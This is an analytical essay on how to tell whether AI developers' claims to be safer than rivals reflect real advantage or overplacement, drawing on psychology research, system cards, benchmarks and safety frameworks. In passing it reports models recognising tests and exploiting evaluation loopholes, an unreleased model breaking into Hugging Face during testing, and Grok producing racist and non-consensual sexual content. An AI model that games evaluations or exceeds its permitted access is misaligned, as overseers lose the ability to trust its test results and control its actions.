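# AI developers' claims to be safer than their rivals: telling overplacement from real advantage

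## What overplacement is, and why it matters when developers compare their safety

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, often tell the public that their models or practices are safer than their competitors'. Such a comparative safety claim can be true, it can express a sincere but inflated view of the company's own lead, an error psychologists call overplacement, or it can be advertising that nobody inside the company believes. People outside the company hear the same words in each case and have to decide how much weight to give them.

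OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, calling it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on its community forum. An aligned model is one that acts as its users and makers intend. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes a narrower claim, that Astra causes "fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested". Frontier models are the most capable ones of the day. OpenAI backed this claim with an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks that it had chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Astra scored 2.4% (lower is safer), against 9.5% to 18.3% for three of Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI gave no figure on this benchmark for Google's model. Further down the page, OpenAI also acknowledged a drawback that the headline does not suggest, which is that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

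Anthropic had made a similar claim in November 2025. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called that model "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". It also said, without the "we suspect", that the model was harder than any other frontier model to trick with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The two superlatives, made more than nine months apart, do not strictly contradict each other, since each could have been true at the time.

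Other claims are looser. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promotes the company as a safer version of what came before, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, claimed in a deposition made public in February 2026 that OpenAI's ChatGPT was linked to suicides and Grok was not, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026). When Musk testified against OpenAI that April, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that Grok had posted racist messages and created sexual images of people without their consent, which the trial had not yet touched on. A developer that does better than a rival on one kind of harm may still do much worse on another.

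Some safety claims involve no comparison with rivals. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google called Gemini 3 the most secure model it had yet released, which is a comparison only with Google's own earlier models.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers long used the word "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, and showed that a person can make one of these errors without the others.

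Overestimation is believing that one's own performance is better than it is, regardless of how anyone else performs. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins gives the example of professional golfers, who typically think they sink around 75% of their six-foot putts when the average is closer to 55%. In the same way, a developer overestimates itself if it thinks its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it refuses 90%.

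Overplacement is believing that one's lead over others is larger than it is, and underplacement is the opposite. In the stock example, 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Many of them are right, though. As Moore and Healy note, most people can be above average if the distribution is skewed, for example by a few terrible drivers, although most people cannot be above the median. We therefore can't infer much from the 93% figure about whether any particular driver is mistaken. Similarly, when several developers each claim to be the safest, at most one can be right on a given measure at a given time, but one may well be.

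Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants. For example, someone guessing the length of the Nile might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true length. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. A developer would be overprecise if it felt certain of an eight-point lead over its rivals based on a test that could as easily have shown a lead of two points or fourteen.

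Moore and Healy's experiment suggests that a company can be frank about its own faults and still be unfair about its competitors. They gave 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some medium and some hard. After each quiz, before seeing any results, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, where the average score was 8.86, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but underestimated the other person's by more (about 0.70, by subtraction), so they overplaced themselves by 0.48. On the hard quizzes, where the average was 0.71, they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 but underplaced themselves by 1.36. Moore and Healy attribute the pattern to people knowing less about others than about themselves, which can produce overplacement even without vanity.

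Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in their ranges, but the ranges contained the actual score 73% of the time.

Guessing trivia scores differs greatly from judging a rival company's safeguards, so the sizes of the students' errors will not carry over. The distinction between the errors probably still applies, since it follows from their definitions. Researchers have also studied overplacement less than the fame of overconfidence would suggest. Of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found by searching for "overconfidence", about 64% examined overestimation and only about 5% overplacement, though a search for "better-than-average" returned another 146 articles.

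### Measuring overplacement

Moore and Healy measure overplacement by taking the lead that a person believes in and subtracting the lead that the person really has:

overplacement = (belief about self − belief about rivals) − (own actual score − rivals' actual score)

For developers, the first bracket is the safety gap a company believes exists between itself and its rivals, and the second is the actual gap. A company has no single mind, so its "belief" has to mean something like the estimate its leaders act on.

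Suppose a developer believes its model would score 90 out of 100 for safety and its rivals' models would score 70. A common test, meaning one test run in the same way on several developers' models, then gives its model 88 and the rivals' models 80. The developer believed it led by 20 points but actually leads by 8, so it overplaces itself by 12 points even though it is ahead. Showing that a developer exaggerates its lead therefore does not show that its rivals are just as safe.

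Of the 12 points, 2 come from the developer overrating itself (90 against 88) and 10 from it underrating its rivals (70 against 80). The developer could remove up to 10 points of the error by examining its rivals' models carefully, but at most 2 by testing its own model more carefully.

*The End of Overconfidence* (Krueger and Heck, 2021), a review of a later book by Moore, uses a different definition. It describes overplacement as a positive difference between a person's self-assessment and their assessment of others, without correcting for how they actually compare. By that definition, the developer in the example overplaces itself by the full 20 points, and so does a developer that correctly believes it has a 20-point lead. The corrected measure is the useful one for judging safety claims, because the uncorrected one counts every company that thinks it is ahead as biased, even if it is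 right.

A developer's claimed gap, the lead it states in public, may differ from the lead it believes it has. Suppose a company privately thinks it leads by 5 points, advertises a lead of 20, and in fact leads by 8. Its advertising overstates its lead by 12 points, the same amount as in the first example, but the company underplaces itself by 3. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from its advertising would wrongly conclude that it overplaces itself. OpenAI's benchmark figures for Astra likewise show a claimed gap of 7.1 percentage points over the best-scoring Claude model. They do not settle what OpenAI's leaders privately think of Anthropic's models, and because OpenAI ran the comparison on its own benchmark, they do not yet amount to a common test run by a neutral party.

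The actual gap is less certain than the figures of 88 and 80 suggest, because outsiders can only estimate it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will score higher than it should. If this happens more with one developer's models than another's, the measured gap will also be wrong.

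### Possible verdicts

An observer who has examined a claim can reach one of four verdicts. In every row of the table, the developer rates itself at 90 and its rivals at 70, and only the results of the common test change.

| Verdict | Test result (developer / rivals) | Actual gap | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advantage | 89 / 70 | 19 | 1 |
| Real but exaggerated advantage | 88 / 80 | 8 | 12 |
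| No advantage | 81 / 83 | −2 | 22 |
| Undetermined | 88 / 80, but the gap could be off by 10 either way | −2 to 18 | 2 to 22 |

Krueger and Heck recommend a simpler way to sort people who think they are better than average, by checking whether they actually are. This separates warranted confidence from error, and it is the right place to begin. But it groups together the developer that leads by 19 points and the one that leads by 8. Both believe they lead by 20, so the first is off by 1 point and the second by 12. A buyer paying extra for the safer model would want to know which one it is dealing with.

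"Undetermined" means the test is too rough to show whether the developer is ahead, not that it has no advantage. In the last row of the table, the developer may lead by as much as 18 points. Even that is less than the 20 points it believes it leads by, so it is exaggerating to some degree whether or not it is ahead.

### The documents outsiders rely on, and who needs the answer

Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. A system card is a developer's report on the tests and known risks of a model it releases. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests of the model's safeguards and honesty, and an alignment assessment that covered sycophancy and the capacity for sabotage. System cards can also include findings unfavourable to the developer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic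 harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

Developers can also publish late or not at all. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks gave no details of the results, Fortune (2025) reported. Outsiders therefore have no results to compare, and their verdict on the model should be "undetermined".

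A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks trigger which precautions. OpenAI's, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached it, and launched the model with safeguards that make it refuse advanced tasks such as writing working exploits. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The rules keep changing, and Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024. Each company sets its own thresholds, so "Critical" at OpenAI has no fixed equivalent at Anthropic, which sorts chemical and biological risks into levels called CB-1 and CB-2.

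An outside safety index scores several developers on one scale. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades companies, largely on their practices. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and put Anthropic first, as Krishan (2026) recounts in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores the models instead. Its index, introduced on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines five evaluations of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company with careful rules could release a model that is easy to trick, and the reverse is also possible, so ranking first in one index is weak support for a claim about what the other measures.

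Buyers have the most immediate use for a verdict on these claims. Anthropic wrote in its Opus 4.5 announcement that customers often use Claude for critical tasks and "want to be assured" that it can withstand attacks. A company that relies on such an assurance and picks the wrong supplier bears the damage. The actual safety gap between developers is nearly all that matters to a buyer, but regulators also have reason to care about the gap that developers believe exists. Most of the industry's risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, and a regulator that leaves some of the judgement to companies needs to know how well they judge. Investors may be paying for a reputation for safety that could shrink if all developers took the same test.

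Staff choose where to work partly on the basis of such claims, and some have begun to doubt their own employers. *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too powerful to release"; Liu, November 2026) relayed a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were no longer sure their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released to the public. Liu also noted that some members of the public see such warnings as boasting. The warnings could be partly sincere and partly boastful, which is another reason to distinguish what a company says from what its employees believe.

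Developers also have a stake in comparing themselves accurately. A company that thinks it is 20 points ahead has little reason to study a rival's safeguards, but if it thought the lead was 8 points, it might study them and find several worth copying. Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its precautions when rivals release comparable models with weaker ones. Under such a rule, a company that underrates its rivals by 10 points could drop a safeguard that they still have.

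## Writing the claim down in a form that can be tested

An observer who wants to check a comparative safety claim first has to work out what the developer is claiming. It helps to copy the claim word for word and then fill in six fields:

- what the developer is comparing: a model by itself, a model together with its safeguards, or a company practice
- the rivals it compares itself with
- the kind of safety it means
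- the versions of the models, and the date
- the evidence it offers, including who ran the tests
- who made the claim, and where

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, described Muse Spark, a model introduced in April 2026, as "leading all peer models" at refusing requests about biological and chemical weapons. Most of the fields are easy to fill in. The peers are OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the main evidence on biology is BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and toxins.

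The first field takes more care. Meta ran the refusal tests on Meta AI, its consumer product, which adds safeguards around Muse Spark. It tested the rival models through their programming interfaces (APIs), which leave out any protections that exist only in the rivals' own apps. Meta AI's 98.0% refusal rate therefore measures a whole product, while Claude's 95.4% measures something closer to a bare model. The difference can be large. Meta tested both Muse Spark alone and Meta AI in its Thinking mode for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and the rates were 62.9% and 50.1%, respectively.

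The full claim Meta's evidence supports is that Meta AI, as deployed in April 2026, refused more BioTIER prompts than three rival models did through their APIs. A repeat of the test in which Claude refused more would refute it. Meta also wrote that Meta AI matched or beat the others when testers added standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. But Meta's own figures show that under one of the five attacks on BioTIER, Claude refused 94.4% of requests and Meta AI refused 92.6%.

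The version field matters because one name can cover several models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores, as Chan recounts in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in use. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that the scores for its own earlier models came from recent snapshots and might differ from those it had published before. Meta wrote a separate report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a variant of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents, so a claim about Muse Spark may not hold for the variant.

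In the evidence field, an observer should note whether the developer tested every model in the same way. OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test after letting it reason step by step, and compared this with rivals' scores achieved without such reasoning. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested like the others, according to Chan. The observer should also note whether the tester was independent, although this is often hard to establish. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

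### Eight claims from 2025 and 2026

Many safety claims that sound competitive compare a model only with its predecessors, as Google's claim for Gemini 3 did. Google DeepMind made the same kind of claim for Gemini 2.5 in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), as did OpenAI (2026) for the safeguards on GPT-5.5. If a model's safety score rises from 60 to 75 while a rival's stays at 85, the developer can truthfully announce its safest model ever and still be 10 points behind. OpenAI made both kinds of claim about Astra, comparing it with its own GPT-5.6 Sol on its deployment safety site and with other developers' models on the launch page. Only the launch page comparison is relevant to whether OpenAI leads its rivals.

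Developers can also imply a comparison. On the product page for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the sentence about safety uses the word "stronger" without naming a rival, but the chart beside it plots the model against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Readers will probably take "stronger" to mean stronger than Claude. An observer should record the chart too, because the sentence alone would leave the second field empty.

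Claims about company practice are often implicit too. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, pledged that the company would stop developing any system that might escape its control, and suggested that few competitors took this view. Fortune (2025) had already interpreted Microsoft's slogan "humanist superintelligence" as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta. Whether the pledge was unusual depends on the date, because rivals' commitments change. In July 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

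Microsoft was far more specific in *MAI-DS-R1*, the page documenting its modified version of R1, a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It named two competing models and the test it used.

| Who, when and where | Words | What is compared, and with whom | Kind of safety | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2025, blog post | "our most secure model family to date" | Gemini 2.5 models with Google's earlier ones | Security against attacks | A white paper |
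| OpenAI, April 2026, system card | "our strongest set of safeguards to date" | GPT-5.5's safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones | Preventing misuse | OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI, September 2026, deployment safety site | "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Astra with OpenAI's earlier model | Respecting security boundaries and the limits of a task | A new set of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI, September 2026, launch page | "fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested" | Astra with models including three of Anthropic's | Avoiding bad behaviour when using a computer | OpenAI's own benchmark |
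| Meta, April 2026, safety report | "leading all peer models" | Meta AI with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refusing requests about biological and chemical weapons | BioTIER, other outside tests and an internal chemistry test |
| Microsoft AI, 2025, model page | "outperforms both R1-1776 and the original R1 model in minimizing harmful content" | MAI-DS-R1 with models by Perplexity and DeepSeek | Withholding harmful content | 320 queries from the HarmBench test |
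| Microsoft AI, June 2026, product page | "stronger safety on sensitive content without sacrificing helpfulness" | MAI-Thinking-1 with an unnamed rival; the chart shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | A chart of scores by type of harm |
| Suleyman of Microsoft, December 2025, Bloomberg interview | "kind of a novel position in the industry" | Microsoft's practice with that of the industry | Keeping AI under human control | The pledge itself |

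The claim for MAI-DS-R1 is the easiest of the eight to check, because anyone with the three models can rerun the queries. It also sets a low bar, because a model could comfortably beat DeepSeek's R1 and remain far behind the leaders. In scores that the Future of Life Institute compiled in *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), R1 received 0.47 out of 1 on HarmBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5 received 0.98.

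OpenAI has also committed to making a comparative claim under certain conditions. Its safety framework, like some others, lets it relax its precautions when a rival's are weaker. If it does so, it must stay stricter than that rival and publish evidence that it has, according to the text reproduced in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to say which safeguards it had compared and how.

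### When a developer reports that a rival does better

Meta's report contains several comparisons unfavourable to its own model, Muse Spark. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 3.0% for Gemini, 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude. In a test of harmful actions by models working as agents, Muse Spark took such actions in 47.7% of cases and Gemini in 51.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. Meta described its tests of attacks on agents as a baseline for future products, because Meta AI did not yet let the model act through users' connected tools in the way most of these attacks require.

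Such admissions deserve more trust than boasts because the developer has little to gain by inventing them, but they still need careful reading. In the report's opening summary, Meta wrote that Muse Spark was susceptible to these attacks "like many peer models", without saying how much better the peers had done.

Developers sometimes publish a rival's results next to their own. In 2025 OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Claude was better at obeying system-level safety rules but more vulnerable to creative jailbreaks. An observer should record these as two claims because they concern different kinds of safety and favour different companies.

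### How vague words protect a claim

If a claim is vague enough, no result can count against it. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta wrote that Muse Spark's results "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". In its full report, Meta acknowledges gaps in the model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse of agents. The two statements do not formally conflict, because Meta never said how many attacks a strong safeguard has to stop.

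In the same post, Meta placed Muse Spark "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias". Several models can be at the frontier, so the statement could still be true if Muse Spark came third. Microsoft wrote "stronger" without saying than what, so it can choose the comparison later. If its model turned out to be less safe than Claude, Microsoft could say it had meant a comparison with its own earlier work.

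One check is to ask what result would make the claim false. If no result would, the claim is too vague to test, which doesn't make it false. It would be unfair to choose a strict reading of such a claim, refute it and count that against the developer. Chan, writing about capability claims, observed that specific statements about benchmarks are almost always correct even when the headlines mislead. It is fairer to test the specific statement and record separately how far the headline goes beyond it.

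### Safest by one's own definition

Even a precise claim depends on what the developer counts as safety. The table below shows four measures from Meta's report, in percent, with the best result on each in bold.

| Measure | Muse Spark (Meta) | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous biology requests (higher is safer) | **98.0** | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
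| Staying honest under pressure (higher is safer) | 89.1 | **90.3** | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Falling for prompt injection (lower is safer) | 11.7 | 2.0 | **0.2** | 3.0 |
| Obeying the right instruction when several conflict (higher is safer) | 80.3 | 82.3 | 80.9 | **86.5** |

Each of the four developers comes first on one test. Meta could call its model the safest if safety means refusing dangerous requests, and OpenAI could if safety means honesty, although it leads Meta on honesty by only 1.2 points. A company could also define safety as openness, which none of these tests measures. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" for publishing how it wants its models to behave and the standing instructions it gives them. Another developer might call itself open because it releases its model's weights, the numbers the model runs on, so that outsiders can study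 it. But Stein-Perlman points out that anyone who has the weights can easily disable the safeguards, so this kind of openness can make misuse easier.

Definitions of safety can also conflict. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes safety as something that "asks models to refuse user requests". By that standard, a model that refused everything would be perfectly safe. But in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company says it also treats unnecessary refusals as defects. Meta's extra safeguards look worse by this second standard. Muse Spark alone refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Meta AI in its Instant mode refused 30.3%.

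Psychologists have found that people exploit this kind of ambiguity when they rate themselves. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, asked students to compare themselves with their peers on various traits. The students rated themselves more favourably on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sophisticated, than on narrow ones, such as being punctual. Their ratings also became more self-serving when they had more criteria to choose from. "Safe" is at least as ambiguous as "sophisticated", so we should expect several developers to believe sincerely that they are the safest. However, the study tested students rather than companies, and a developer may have a good reason for its definition, such as having worked hardest on the risk it considers most serious.

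Averaging several tests does not remove the problem. In the 2025 Stanford scores, OpenAI led on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. Anthropic led on a test of social bias, and Google on one that checks, among other things, whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. OpenAI had the best average, 0.98 to Anthropic's 0.97. But HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 across the six developers' models, and no other test had a range wider than 0.08, so differences in the average mostly reflect HarmBench. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) presents separate leaderboards for standard benchmarks, adversarial attacks, performance across languages and compliance. An observer can also keep the measures separate, testing the claim first by the developer's own definition of safety and then by others that matter to the buyer or regulator.

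### Whether the evidence supports the claim

A developer may publish many results without explaining why they show that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman made this criticism in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025), after examining OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on dangerous capabilities. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still judged that the model was just short of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores.

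Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often failed to draw out everything their models could do, which makes the models look safer. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company counted several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged picking these examples for effect, and Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous despite the higher score. But changes this large mean that one developer's "below the threshold" result may reflect a weaker effort to draw out a model's abilities than another's.

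By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and claimed that safeguards kept the risk down. They now had to show that the safeguards worked instead of explaining why high scores were harmless. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had provided decent evidence that their safeguards worked against misuse through their APIs, and that Google DeepMind had provided almost none. That October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard, and still called for more transparency where disclosure was limited.

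Meta's 2026 report gives more of the reasoning that Stein-Perlman had found missing. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards partly because the model scored at least "possibly enabling" on half or more of the tasks in each of three groups, covering chemical, biological and operational obstacles to an attack. On cybersecurity, Meta explained that the model solved 70% of isolated challenges but completed none of ten full attacks on networks of several machines, so it could not yet combine its skills. But Meta's summary of the cybersecurity results does not specify how many full attacks would have raised the rating, and Meta's standard for safeguards against fixed jailbreaks requires "substantial" refusal without giving a number.

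OpenAI's rule for Astra has a similar limit. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), the company requires stronger safeguards once a model can find and exploit new security flaws and can plan and carry out novel attacks, with little or no human help. Outsiders can learn from these criteria which abilities matter, but not how often a model has to succeed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Without numerical thresholds, two developers could get the same test result and reach opposite conclusions about whether their models were safe.

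## Finding out what the developer believes about itself and its rivals

Overplacement is an error of belief, and a company may advertise a lead that it does not believe it has. An observer who has written down a claim therefore still has to find out whether the developer believes it. The main kinds of evidence of belief, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake, are advertising, system cards, statements made under oath or securities law, internal documents, and decisions that cost the company money.

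### What companies say in public

Advertising is the weakest evidence of what a developer believes, because a boast can attract customers whether or not the company believes it. US courts don't require an advertiser to prove vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Specific factual claims are riskier. The Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for such a claim before publishing it, and competitors can sue over false ones under the Lanham Act. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), an appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading once Papa John's combined it with specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the misleading claims mattered to buyers.

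By this standard, OpenAI's "most intelligent and aligned model in the world" would probably count as puffery if it stood alone, while "fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested" would need evidence. We can therefore infer slightly more about OpenAI's beliefs from the second claim, since the company presumably thought it could defend the results. But we can't infer whether OpenAI thinks it leads on other kinds of safety.

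System cards are somewhat better evidence because they contain details that outsiders can check, but the developer still chooses which tests to report. They are most informative when they report results that are unfavorable to the developer. Meta published figures showing that prompt injection worked far more often against Muse Spark than against Claude, so Meta almost certainly did not believe that it led on that measure.

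Sworn testimony is better evidence of what a witness believes than of what is true, because a witness commits perjury only by knowingly lying. Musk's deposition is a reason to think he believed that ChatGPT was linked to suicides and Grok was not. But he was suing OpenAI at the time and had a strong incentive to pick a comparison that favoured Grok.

Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can owe investors damages for important false statements in its registration statement, the document it files beforehand. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that these can include opinions the company does not sincerely hold. "We believe our models are safer than our competitors' models" would therefore be better evidence of what a developer believes in a registration statement than on a product page.

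Warnings in such a document are weaker evidence of what a company believes, because a company that has warned investors about a danger is better protected if it materialises. Anthropic devoted 90 pages of its October 2026 filing to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning does not compare Anthropic's technology with anyone else's.

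The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 filing closely, and none of his ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is a claim to be safer than rivals. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. This does not show that Anthropic doubts its lead, because lawyers would probably advise any company to leave out a comparison it might later have to prove.

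### What staff think, and what companies give up

Internal documents are harder to dismiss because employees usually write them to inform colleagues rather than impress customers. They rarely reach the public except through lawsuits and leaks, so outsiders often have to rely on what employees tell journalists. For example, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) revealed staff doubts about releasing the strongest internal models, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

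These views are about how safe a company's own models are, so they concern overestimation rather than overplacement. An OpenAI researcher could think that OpenAI's models are too dangerous to release and that Anthropic's are even more dangerous. People who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the interviews suggest that a company's staff and leaders can disagree. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

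When staff and leaders disagree, the leaders' estimate matters most for predicting what the company will do. But it can be hard to tell which leader's estimate that is. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the frameworks it examined don't make clear who has the final say or a veto over major steps such as pausing development.

Faking a belief is most expensive when it means making decisions that lose money. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also required new monitoring when training its most capable models, at a cost of roughly 20% in extra computing. A company only pretending to worry would be unlikely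 to pay that much. Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War, which alleged that the company would not provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

However, neither decision is much evidence of how much safer each company believes it is than its rivals. OpenAI's monitoring makes sense if its own models are dangerous, however dangerous other companies' models are, and Anthropic's refusal was about how customers may use AI. Better evidence would be a decision that benefits the company only if it is safer than its rivals. For example, a developer could promise to compensate any customer harmed by a prompt injection attack. If an attack costs $1 million and the yearly chance of one is 0.2%,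 the promise costs an average of $2,000 per customer a year. At a 2% chance, it costs $20,000. A developer that believed it was ten times as secure as its rivals should be happy to offer terms they could not afford to match.

### Rules that depend on rivals' safeguards

Some developers' own rules already let them relax their precautions when a rival's are weaker. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these provisions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. They found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' models.

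The provisions differ a great deal. The table includes Anthropic's later replacement for the clause that GovAI studied.

| Developer and date | Provision | What it has to judge about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Whether the other model has passed the threshold, and how good its safeguards are |
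| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must match rivals' overall safety if all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk | How strong every such rival's case is |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but must stay more protective than that rival | The rival's capabilities and safeguards |
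| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | Those models' capabilities and security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | Whether another model would do instead |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models with open weights | What those tools can do |
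| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools | What those tools can do, if they include rivals' models |

Some of these texts have changed or may soon change. Google DeepMind has issued a newer version of its framework than the one in the table. OpenAI's clause comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called its foundation in May 2026. By August the company was rewriting the framework, and in late September it was still working on one for its new practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

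Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic justified their provisions in any detail. Anthropic argued in 2025 that if another developer had already created a serious danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected system would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues found this intuitively reasonable, since a company may well ask why it should pay for precautions that barely make the world safer. But they pointed out that an aircraft manufacturer would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

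To apply such a rule, a company has to get three judgements right:

1. The rival's model really is as dangerous as the rule requires.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The first judgement is hard to make even about a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

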